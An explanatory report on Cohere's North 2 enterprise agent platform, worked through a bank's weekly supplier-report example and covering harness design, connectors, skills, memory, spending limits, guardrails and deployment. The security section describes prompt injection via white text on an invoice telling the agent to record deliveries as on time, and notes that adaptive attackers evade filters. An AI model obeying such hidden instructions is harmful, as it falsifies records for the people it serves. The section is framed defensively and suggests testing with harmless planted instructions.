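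According to Cohere's *Orchestrate agentic workflows with full control*, North has a plan mode in which the employee can review and edit the approach before North builds the automation. This is the easiest time to correct the definition of "late", since a mistake in the plan would be repeated every Monday. The employee can then try the automation in a sandbox, a separate test area, before using it for real work. North also tracks versions, so a colleague can see what someone changed.

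North 2 has ready-made templates and a drag-and-drop builder for people who prefer to see the steps laid out. The employee could use the builder to move the approval step ahead of the step that emails the report. The builder also shows how the automation is performing while it runs.

Cohere's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Agents & Automations* distinguishes structured automations, such as routing a request, from more flexible agents that gather context and make decisions. The supplier report could use both. Fetching the delivery records is the same every week, so an automation is enough. Finding out why a delivery was late suits an agent better, because it might mean reading an email thread one week and a strike notice the next.

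### How the harness runs the task

On Monday morning the harness takes over. Cohere's *Agent Harness*, an explainer that covers harnesses in general, describes a cycle that would work like this for the supplier report:

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with operating instructions, information about the task and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model asks for a tool, such as one that reads last week's deliveries.
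3. The harness checks whether it should allow the request, runs the tool and passes the result back.
4. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats until the report is ready.

The model therefore cannot access the delivery system directly. It can only send requests to the harness, which determines whether and how to carry them out. The harness also keeps track of the task between steps. If the bank has 40 suppliers and a connection fails after the 25th, a good harness can continue with the 26th instead of starting again.

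Small differences in the reliability of each step compound over a long task. If an agent needs 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A harness that caught and fixed half of the errors would raise the success rate to 99% for each step and 82% for the whole task. Cohere says the new harness allows "more sophisticated, reliable" automations, but it gave no completion rates at launch.

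### How the agent finds contracts and delivery records

The agent needs the penalty clause in each supplier's contract. North searches company files through Compass, another Cohere product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere introduces AI large language model-powered North productivity platform* (2025). Compass extracts information from documents, slides, images and spreadsheets, then searches it with Embed and Rerank. If the search returns the clause on late payment instead of the one on late delivery, the report will be wrong even if the harness runs every later step perfectly.

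For the delivery records themselves, the agent should query the delivery system for every order in a range of dates instead of using search. If 18 of last week's 300 deliveries were late, a search that returns the ten most relevant records would miss at least eight of them. An employee who reviews the plan should check that it uses a full query, because the resulting list alone wouldn't show that late deliveries were missing.

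Connectors link North to the systems that hold such data. The selection has grown since the first version:

| Date or status | Connectors |
|---|---|
| First North, August 2025 | Gmail, Slack, Salesforce, Outlook, SharePoint, Linear |
| Named at the North 2 launch | Slack, GitHub, SharePoint, OneDrive |
| Planned at the launch | PitchBook, S&P Global, FactSet |
| Announced on 17 November 2026 | Crunchbase |

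The launch list comes from Riley and is probably incomplete. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Cohere випустила North 2 для масштабного впровадження агентного АІ в корпоративному секторі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds Outlook, Jira and Notion. It also lists the financial services without marking any as planned, so a buyer who needs FactSet, for example, should ask whether that connector works yet.

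Crunchbase provides data on more than five million companies, including their funding histories and predictions about growth and risk. Customers need their own Crunchbase licence, according to Cohere's *Crunchbase in North*. The supplier report could use the data to identify a young software vendor that may be running out of money. The data would probably be less useful for assessing the firm that delivers the bank's paper, since Cohere recommends the connector mainly for research on startups and venture capital.

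For anything without a ready-made connector, North supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. If the bank built its own purchasing database, its developers could write an MCP server that lets agents query it.

### Skills, libraries and memory

The agent now has the contracts and the records, but it still has to apply the bank's rules. North 2 has three places to keep that kind of knowledge:

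| | What it holds | In the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A reusable method that agents can call | How to calculate whether a delivery is late |
| Library | Shared documents and other assets | The report template and the list of approved suppliers |
| Memory | Context from earlier sessions | The head of purchasing wants results grouped by country |

NVIDIA's *What Are Agent Skills?* describes skills in general as sets of instructions, usually in structured text files. They define which tools an agent should use, which steps it should follow and which limits it must respect. A skill for the bank could tell the agent to add the contract's grace period to the due date and compare the result with the arrival date. If twelve agents use this skill and the bank changes its rule, someone can edit the skill once instead of editing all twelve agents. A mistake in the skill would also affect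 all twelve, so the bank should test changes carefully.

Kerner cites a July 2026 VentureBeat survey in which 68% of enterprises had, in the previous six months, traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business context. A shared library helps most when the information is missing, but it can make inconsistency worse if, for example, nobody removes last year's supplier list when the new one arrives.

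Memory saves the employee from repeating instructions. Teyssier told Kerner that it lets context persist longer across sub-sessions and agents, but did not say how much longer. This omission matters for a weekly report, because the agent has to remember a correction for at least seven days. A customer could test this by giving an agent a harmless preference, such as a date format, and checking whether the agent still follows it after one, four and twelve weeks.

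Remembering too much can also cause trouble. Suppose the employee tells the agent in March to ignore one supplier's delays because of a port strike. If the agent still follows that instruction in June, the report will leave out delays unrelated to the strike. Lasting rules are safer in a skill or a library, where colleagues can read and correct them, and temporary exceptions should have an end date.

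### Approval, the finished report and reuse

The harness can pause for a person's approval before the report goes out. The bank could require this every week, or only when the report proposes a penalty. Administrators can also limit what agents may do without approval. An approval means little if the reviewer has no practical way to check the work. The first North included citations in its answers, so a reviewer could open the clause behind a proposed penalty. But citations don't reveal a late delivery that the report omits, so the reviewer should also compare the number of deliveries in the report with the number in the purchasing system.

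North 2 can also turn a plain-language request into slides, a dashboard or a small app, which the employee can try out in the chat window. The head of purchasing might want three slides for a meeting and a dashboard of delays over the past year. An app could let buyers filter the deliveries and record a reason for each delay. Someone would need to own the app, check its calculations and repair it when the purchasing system changes. Riley describes these apps as something users "prototype", which is a sensible way to treat them.

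Once the report works, the employee can share the agent with other departments. The team that manages the bank's buildings could use it for repair contractors, though it should first check that its contracts define lateness the same way. Other software can also start an automation through North's API, so the bank could run the check as soon as a delivery becomes overdue instead of waiting for Monday.

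### What "interchangeable" means

Teyssier told Kerner that North 2's model, harness, search and embedding components are interchangeable. Cohere presents this as protection against lock-in. In another VentureBeat survey from July, 23% of respondents named lock-in as the top risk of letting a model provider control how agents run, the second most common answer after limits on security and permissions, at 37%. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent companies in general.

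The model is the easiest part to replace. North runs Cohere's own models, such as Command A+, as well as models the customer brings, and a customer can choose a different model for each step. Suppose an agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to produce the supplier report, and a strong model costs $5 per million tokens while a light one costs $0.50. These prices are invented and ignore the usual difference between input and output prices. Using the strong model for everything would cost $2.10 per report, while using it only for the writing would cost $0.30. The saving is worthwhile only if the light model reads the contracts accurately.

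Even switching between two Cohere models can cause problems. The older Command A has a context window of 256,000 tokens, according to Cohere, while Command A+ accepts only 128,000 tokens of input. If an agent collected 200,000 tokens of contracts, they would fit in Command A's context window, but the harness would have to shorten them for Command A+. The bank should therefore rerun its test cases, including those that need human approval, after any change of model.

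Among the search components, the reranker is easy to replace, while a new embedding model ordinarily requires a new index.

The harness is the most surprising item on Teyssier's list. It runs the tools, tracks unfinished tasks and determines when to request approval, so replacing it affects every agent at once. Kerner doesn't report how a customer would replace the harness or how much of North would still work afterwards. A buyer who considers this important could ask Cohere to demonstrate the replacement with one of the buyer's own automations.

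### What a customer would rebuild on leaving

Replacing a part within North is easier than leaving North. If it left, the bank would keep its original documents, any model it brought and any tools it connected through MCP, which other agent platforms can also use. It could also keep its embeddings if it continued to pay for the same Embed model.

Skills could be fairly portable if North can export them in SKILL.md, an open format that, according to NVIDIA, stores a skill as a readable text file. The bank could then take its rule for late deliveries to another platform, though it would need to change any references to North tools. Customers should check whether North supports this export before they write hundreds of skills.

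The bank should expect to rebuild the workflows made in the drag-and-drop builder, along with their schedules, approval steps and permissions. It may also lose the agents' memory, which is another reason to keep important rules elsewhere. Rebuilding the workflow for one supplier report might take a few days, but rebuilding a bank's 500 automations would be a major project, even if every model in them were replaceable.

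### No performance benchmarks for North 2

Cohere gave no performance benchmarks for North 2. Teyssier said applications are harder to benchmark than models, and that Cohere is preparing some figures for release. Results do depend on the customer's files, connectors and choice of model as well as on North. But Cohere could still test the old and new harnesses with the same model and tasks, then report how many tasks each completed, how many tokens each used and how often a person had to step in.

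Cohere did publish a comparison for the first North. In an internal test in January 2025, North beat Microsoft Copilot and Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder on finance, personnel, customer support and IT tasks, SiliconANGLE reported. The test accepted an answer if it was "at least relevant and correct". This measures whether a system can answer questions, which is useful but much easier than producing a correct supplier report every week. The test is also almost two years old, and all three products may have changed since.

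Cohere's newer internal test, Agentic Question Answering, measures how well a model answers business questions using files in connected cloud storage. Another language model grades the answers. *Cohere Agentic Question Answering*, a page on the benchmark site LLM Stats, lists only one model, which scored about 0.7 out of 1 and has 218 billion parameters, the same size as Command A+. The score is evidence about that model and doesn't show whether North 2's harness is better than the old one.

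### Customer results

The most detailed customer result comes from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Cohere (2026) published the case study in February, so it covers the first version of North. CoreWeave's average time to resolve a support request fell from 4–8 days to 2–5 days. If the midpoints of those ranges are representative, the average fell by 42%, from 6 days to 3.5.

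CoreWeave uses two North agents in its customer support process. When a customer reports a problem in Slack, a support engineer starts the first agent, which fills in ticket details such as the customer's region and computing cluster. The engineer checks the details and confirms the ticket. Other software then brings in the right engineering teams, based partly on North's recommendation, and the second agent searches for a likely solution in the documentation and in reviews of past problems.

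It is hard to tell how much of the improvement North caused. Cohere credits both North and better internal procedures, and there was no control group. CoreWeave's engineers previously had to submit requests through a separate support portal before returning to Slack, and removing that step could have saved time without any AI. The case study mentions more accurate routing but gives no figure. Customer satisfaction scores of 4.9 to 5.0 "continued" after the change, which suggests they were already high.

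CoreWeave had North in wide use after about three months and completed the staff training within a week. But it had a lot of help, including a two-day visit from Cohere's staff to map the process. A company that buys North without similar support may need longer.

Other customers have reported less. Bell (2025) had identified more than 100 uses for North by October 2025, but only some of the agents were running, and it published no measurements of time or money saved. Bell also sells Cohere's technology to other organisations as part of its own AI services, so it has an interest in the product's success. Early users of North 2 include LG CNS, a South Korean technology company, and Bell Cyber. Both praised the platform at launch without giving figures.

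## North 2: spending limits, security and private deployment

Administrators use the North Admin console to set who can use North, which models each team gets and how much everyone can spend. An agent needs these limits more than a chatbot does, because the supplier report may run with nobody watching.

### How the spending limits work

North Admin tracks tokens down to the individual user and agent, as Riley reports. Teyssier told Kerner that customers can also break usage down by model and department, and export the figures to their own analytics software. The numbers in this table are invented, but the controls are North's:

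| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Limits how often a user or group can call a model | 10 requests a minute |
| Token rate | Limits how fast they can use tokens | 60,000 tokens a minute |
| User quota | Limits one person's use | 20 million tokens a month |
| Organisation-wide cap | Limits everyone's use combined | 2 billion tokens a month |
| Alert | Warns a team before a limit applies | Message at 80% of the quota |

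Administrators combine the two rates into consumption tiers, so analysts could have a higher tier than occasional users. Cohere lists quotas separately from rate limits, which suggests a quota is a total over some period. Buyers should ask how long that period is, since a daily quota would stop a runaway agent much sooner than a monthly one.

Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Cohere's own update notes, lists two changes that matter to anyone who bills departments for their usage. A fix on 3 November made charts filtered by group include only the selected groups, so earlier charts may have been wrong. Since 4 November, charts split by group have shown only the top ten groups, though the downloadable file still includes them all. A bank with 25 departments would therefore need the file to see usage for every department.

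### An agent stuck in a loop

Suppose someone starts the supplier agent at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the delivery system rejects its request because a password has expired. The agent keeps rewording and resending the request. Each attempt takes ten seconds and uses 20,000 tokens, mostly contract text that the harness resends to the model each time. That comes to 7.2 million tokens an hour. By 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent has used 446 million tokens, which cost $2,232 at an invented price of $5 per million.

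The limits in the table would have very different effects:

- **Request rate:** The agent makes only six requests a minute, so a limit of ten never applies.
- **Token rate:** A limit of 60,000 tokens a minute halves the agent's speed. The loop continues all weekend and costs $1,116.
- **User quota:** At the reduced speed, the agent reaches 20 million tokens at about 11:30 p.m. on Friday and stops. The loop has cost $100.
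- **Organisation-wide cap:** Without a user quota, this limit might not apply at all. But if the bank had already used 1.9 billion tokens that month, the agent would use up the rest by Saturday night, and nobody could use North on Monday.

The alert would go out at about 10:30 p.m. on Friday, an hour before the quota stops the agent, so it helps only if someone is on call.

The quota can also leave an employee with nothing for the rest of the month if the agent's tokens count towards that employee's own allowance. A separate limit for each agent would avoid this. Kerner and Riley both describe tracking by agent but tiers only for users and groups, so a buyer should ask whether North can also cap a single agent. Stopping an agent after five failed attempts would be better still, since the loop would then cost $0.50.

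Neither Kerner nor Riley reports what happens when a limit interrupts a task. If the agent was sending reminders to suppliers and North restarts the task instead of resuming it, some suppliers will get a second reminder. A customer can test this safely by setting a very low quota for an automation that writes to a test file.

### Spending controls in rival products

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar controls:

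| | Organisation | Group | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 2 | Cap | Consumption tiers | Tiers and quotas | Usage tracking |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | – | – | – | Monthly limit |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Default limit | Limits | Individual overrides | – |
| Claude Enterprise | Cap | Limits and shared budgets | Individual limits | – |

The entries for Microsoft and OpenAI come from one-sentence descriptions by Kerner, so a dash doesn't mean that the product lacks the control.

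Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* explains spending limits in much more detail. A group limit applies to each member separately, so a monthly limit of $100 allows a team of 20 to spend up to $2,000 in total. A shared budget of $2,000 would instead let one developer use $600 if others used very little. Individual limits override group limits, and the organisation's limit applies to everyone. Anthropic advises customers to start with group and user limits because reaching the organisation's limit interrupts everybody's work.

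According to the guide, when a user reaches a limit, Claude completes the request in progress and blocks the next one, so a task with several steps may pause halfway. The user can continue when an administrator raises the limit or a new month begins. Usage can slightly exceed a limit before work pauses. Individual limits don't cover some work, such as tasks that employees give Claude in a Slack channel. These tasks count towards the organisation's balance, and administrators have to set a separate limit for them.

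Anthropic sets its limits in dollars, while North's tiers use requests and tokens. If a company uses several models, the same token quota can lead to very different bills. At the invented prices in the supplier report, 20 million tokens cost $100 with the strong model and $10 with the light one. On a company's own hardware, an extra token costs almost nothing, so a quota mainly keeps one department from slowing down everyone else.

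Many companies have no automatic limit at all. In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey, 21% of enterprises only checked what their agents had spent afterwards and had no automatic way to stop one before it exceeded the budget. The survey had 107 respondents, who chose to take part, and 61 of them clearly named one main platform for running agents:

| Main platform | Share of the 61 | Approximate number |
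|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 41% | 25 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 28% | 17 |
| LangChain/LangGraph | 10% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7% | 4 |

Kerner gives no figure for Cohere. Even in a random sample of 61 people, Microsoft's share would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so these figures are only a rough guide to the market.

### Screening for personal data and hidden instructions

North's guardrails scan prompts and responses for personal data, such as names and account numbers, and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will process. For example, a supplier could use white text on an invoice to tell the agent to record every delivery as on time. The model receives the bank's instructions and the invoice as one text, so it can treat the supplier's sentence as an instruction from the bank.

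Administrators can set guardrails for each agent separately. This is useful because a personnel agent needs employees' names, while an agent that answers questions from the public should probably never reveal them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 generally suggests that screening stops many familiar attacks but is much weaker against attackers who study the filter and adapt to it. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and an attacker sends 20 different versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. Making the filter stricter causes more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of 50,000 harmless documents a day, the bank's staff have 250 documents to check each day.

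Kerner and Riley report no detection rates for North. Customers can measure them by hiding harmless instructions in test documents, such as "end your answer with the word banana", and counting how often the agent obeys. The tests should include wordings that the filter's developers probably did not anticipate.

An update on 17 November extended guardrail scans to responses that North delivers all at once instead of word by word. These include responses from chats that run in the background, where a person is least likely to notice a problem. The update also changed the error code for a blocked response from 500, which means the server failed, to 403, which means it refused the request. Programs often retry after a 500 error, so a blocked response could previously have started a loop like the supplier agent's.

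North also scans skills, the reusable instructions that agents share. Since 13 November, each security finding has included the rule behind it and a recommended fix. If an administrator dismisses a finding as a false alarm, North records the reason. A malicious instruction in a shared skill could affect every agent that uses it, so the scan results are worth reviewing before a skill is widely shared.

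### Limiting what an agent can do

Since some attacks will get past the filter, a company also needs to limit the damage they can do. North's autonomy policies restrict agents to authorised actions and send critical decisions to a person. If the supplier agent can read delivery records but not change them, a hidden instruction to alter a record will fail even if the model tries to follow it. The agent could still write a false report, because it is authorised to write reports.

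According to Releasebot, Cohere added more detailed permissions to North on 13 November. For tools connected through MCP, North now separates actions that only read data from those that write or delete it. Users can let a write or delete action always run without approval, require approval each time or block it. Their choice applies wherever they use that tool.

Some connectors have stricter rules. An agent can send a Slack message only after the user approves it. In Outlook, it can only save a draft for the user to send, and it can't write drafts in automations. A bank that wants North to email its supplier report every Monday would therefore need another way to send it.

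Approval works best when requests are rare. Checking 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and many people would soon approve them without looking. People are more likely to check each request properly if approval is required only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

North's logs, which Kerner says record changes in detail, can help a company find out what went wrong. HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems, uses North for agents that process untrusted data. Its chief technology officer, Jacob Rideout, said the company switched these agents on only once its team could see and control what they were doing. Cohere supplied his statement, which includes no figures on attacks or errors.

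In the early test version released in November, North's new retention settings can permanently delete files from local libraries after a set period, along with their entries in the search index. The library setting doesn't affect employees' personal files or libraries that North copies from another system, so a company that has to delete old data would have to delete those separately.

### What the certifications cover

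Cohere lists three main security and management certifications in its Trust Center:

| Certification | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether security controls worked over a period of time |
| ISO 27001 | How an organisation manages information security |
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems |

In a SOC 2 Type 2 review, an outside auditor examines evidence that a company followed its own controls, such as removing former employees' access. In an older post, *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II*, Cohere committed to repeating the review every year.

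These certifications are good evidence that Cohere has working security procedures. They don't show that North's software is free of vulnerabilities, that its guardrails stop prompt injection or that its agents give correct answers. They also don't prevent customers from giving every agent permission to delete files.

Buyers should also check which systems the auditors examined. Kerner writes that North holds all three certifications, while a Cohere security page mentions SOC 2 in connection with its hosted API platform. If a bank runs North in its own building, an audit of Cohere's servers doesn't cover the bank's servers, passwords or staff.

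### Where North can run

Customers can have Cohere run North for them or run it themselves. Cohere's *Deployment options* offers North through Model Vault, the managed service that also hosts Embed and Rerank. The other choices are a private section of a cloud provider's data centre, the customer's own machines, or machines with no connection to outside networks:

| | Model Vault | Private cloud | On-premises | Air-gapped |
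|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Service managed by Cohere | Customer's cloud account | Customer's machines | Customer's isolated machines |
| Supplier of the hardware | Cohere and its cloud partners | Cloud provider | Customer | Customer |
| Who installs updates | Cohere | Customer | Customer | Customer, from transferred files |

The last three columns rely partly on Cohere's instructions for deploying its models, and North's arrangements may differ slightly. According to Cohere's *Private deployment overview*, the customer is responsible for the infrastructure, including compatible hardware and drivers, with support from Cohere. According to Cohere's *Private deployments*, Cohere has no access to the data, and setup usually takes less than a day. That time presumably doesn't include buying the hardware, connecting the company's systems or setting everyone's permissions.

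Model Vault requires more trust in Cohere, though the company says it doesn't retain prompts or responses there by default. An encrypted version, in public beta since October, protects data even while a model is processing it. The customer's software sends data only after verifying that the remote machine uses approved hardware and software. Cohere says even its own staff can't see this data.

In early November, the encrypted version was available only in the United States. It supported Embed, Rerank and Parse but not Cohere's Command language models, so a customer who wanted the whole process encrypted would have needed another developer's language model, such as Google's Gemma. Buyers may want to ask whether North itself can run in the encrypted version or only the models it uses.

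### What stops working offline

Cohere's release notes don't list which features work in an air-gapped deployment, but the location of each service answers most of the question:

| | Can work offline | Needs an outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Cohere's models and open models on local machines | Models hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon |
| Company data | Local libraries and internal databases | Slack, Google Drive and OneDrive |
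| Outside information | Files that staff bring in | Web search, PitchBook and Crunchbase |

North supports vLLM, open-source software for running language models on a company's own hardware, so customers with air-gapped deployments can use models other than Cohere's. Connectors for self-hosted versions of products such as SharePoint and GitHub might also work in these deployments, but a customer should test each one before signing a contract.

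The isolation also improves security. A hidden instruction to send the bank's contracts to an outside address would fail because the machine can't reach that address. But the agent could still delete internal records or show a confidential contract to the wrong employee, so an air-gapped system needs the same permissions and approval rules as any other.

### Running costs and price

Cohere doesn't publish a price for North, and told Kerner that it depends on the scale and complexity of the deployment, including infrastructure, usage patterns, support and customisation. Buyers therefore can't compare North's price with a rival's until they have negotiated a quote. A quote that lists licence, support, setup and computing costs separately would make the comparison easier, since a low licence fee could come with a large hardware bill.

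Riley reports that Cohere's models produce more tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, and Cohere expects this to lower North's running costs. Kari Briski, a vice-president at Nvidia, which has an interest in selling the processors, said this helps North "deliver more tokens for less". Riley gives no figures and doesn't say what Cohere compared these processors with.

The possible saving depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and its speed rises from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per second:

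| Share of the time in use | Cost per million tokens before | Cost per million tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.78 | $1.85 |
| 25% | $11.11 | $7.41 |

The faster server reduces the cost by a third if there is enough work to use its extra speed. But a slower server in constant use is much cheaper per token than a fast one that sits idle three quarters of the time. A company with only a few hundred occasional users may therefore pay less by renting capacity than by buying its own servers. If it uses a model hosted by another vendor, the Nvidia improvement may not affect its bill.

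AMD's *Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) describes private deployments on the company's Instinct processors, so buyers aren't limited to Nvidia hardware and can negotiate with more than one supplier.

Better search can also lower costs. In Cohere's full Rerank 5 launch figures, which Releasebot reproduces, turning on Context Focus at a threshold of 0.4 cut an agent's token use by 34% and raised its accuracy from 49% to 58% across 17 datasets. Adding the reranker to keyword search had raised accuracy from 46% to 49%, so Context Focus accounted for most of the improvement.

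### Security updates and the purchase of AISLE

On 17 November, Cohere released North 2.1.1, which fixed security problems in several parts of the platform, including the Tables feature and backend authentication, which checks who is making a request. Cohere also updated the sandbox where agents run Python code, after testers trying to break into it found weaknesses, and replaced third-party software components that had known vulnerabilities.

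The notes don't state how severe the problems are or mention any attacks that exploited them. Authentication problems can be serious because other controls depend on North identifying the user correctly. Customers who run North themselves should install the update promptly.

Cohere released the same security fixes for two older versions in updates 2.0.6 and 1.15.15. It had updated version 1.14 on 4 November to fix a problem in North Admin, but the 17 November notes include no update for it. Customers who still use 1.14 may want to ask Cohere whether the newer problems affect them.

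Cohere released eight numbered versions of North 2 in the four weeks to 17 November. Frequent releases fix known problems sooner, but they create a lot of work for air-gapped customers. Cohere's *Single container on private clouds* describes how such customers copy a model's software package into their internal store. A bank that transfers North updates this way only once a month could run software with a known vulnerability for weeks. A dishonest employee might be able to reach that system easily, even though outsiders would find it hard.

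Cohere has also bought AISLE, which builds systems that find and repair previously unknown software vulnerabilities with little human help. Cohere announced the proposed purchase on 15 October and completed it on 13 November. On the same day, it announced that the team behind cubic, an AI code review tool, was joining the company.

AISLE's three founders now have senior roles at Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek leads Cohere Cyber, a new cybersecurity business, and Jaya Baloo is responsible for security across the company. Stanislav Fort leads research on AI security and works on Cohere's models. Cohere also plans to expand AISLE's office in Prague into its global centre for AI cybersecurity.

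The purchase could help Cohere find flaws in North's code before attackers do. Fort's research is more likely to help with prompt injection, which can work even when the code has no flaws. Version 2.1.1 came out only four days after the purchase closed, so customers will have to judge AISLE's effect from later releases.
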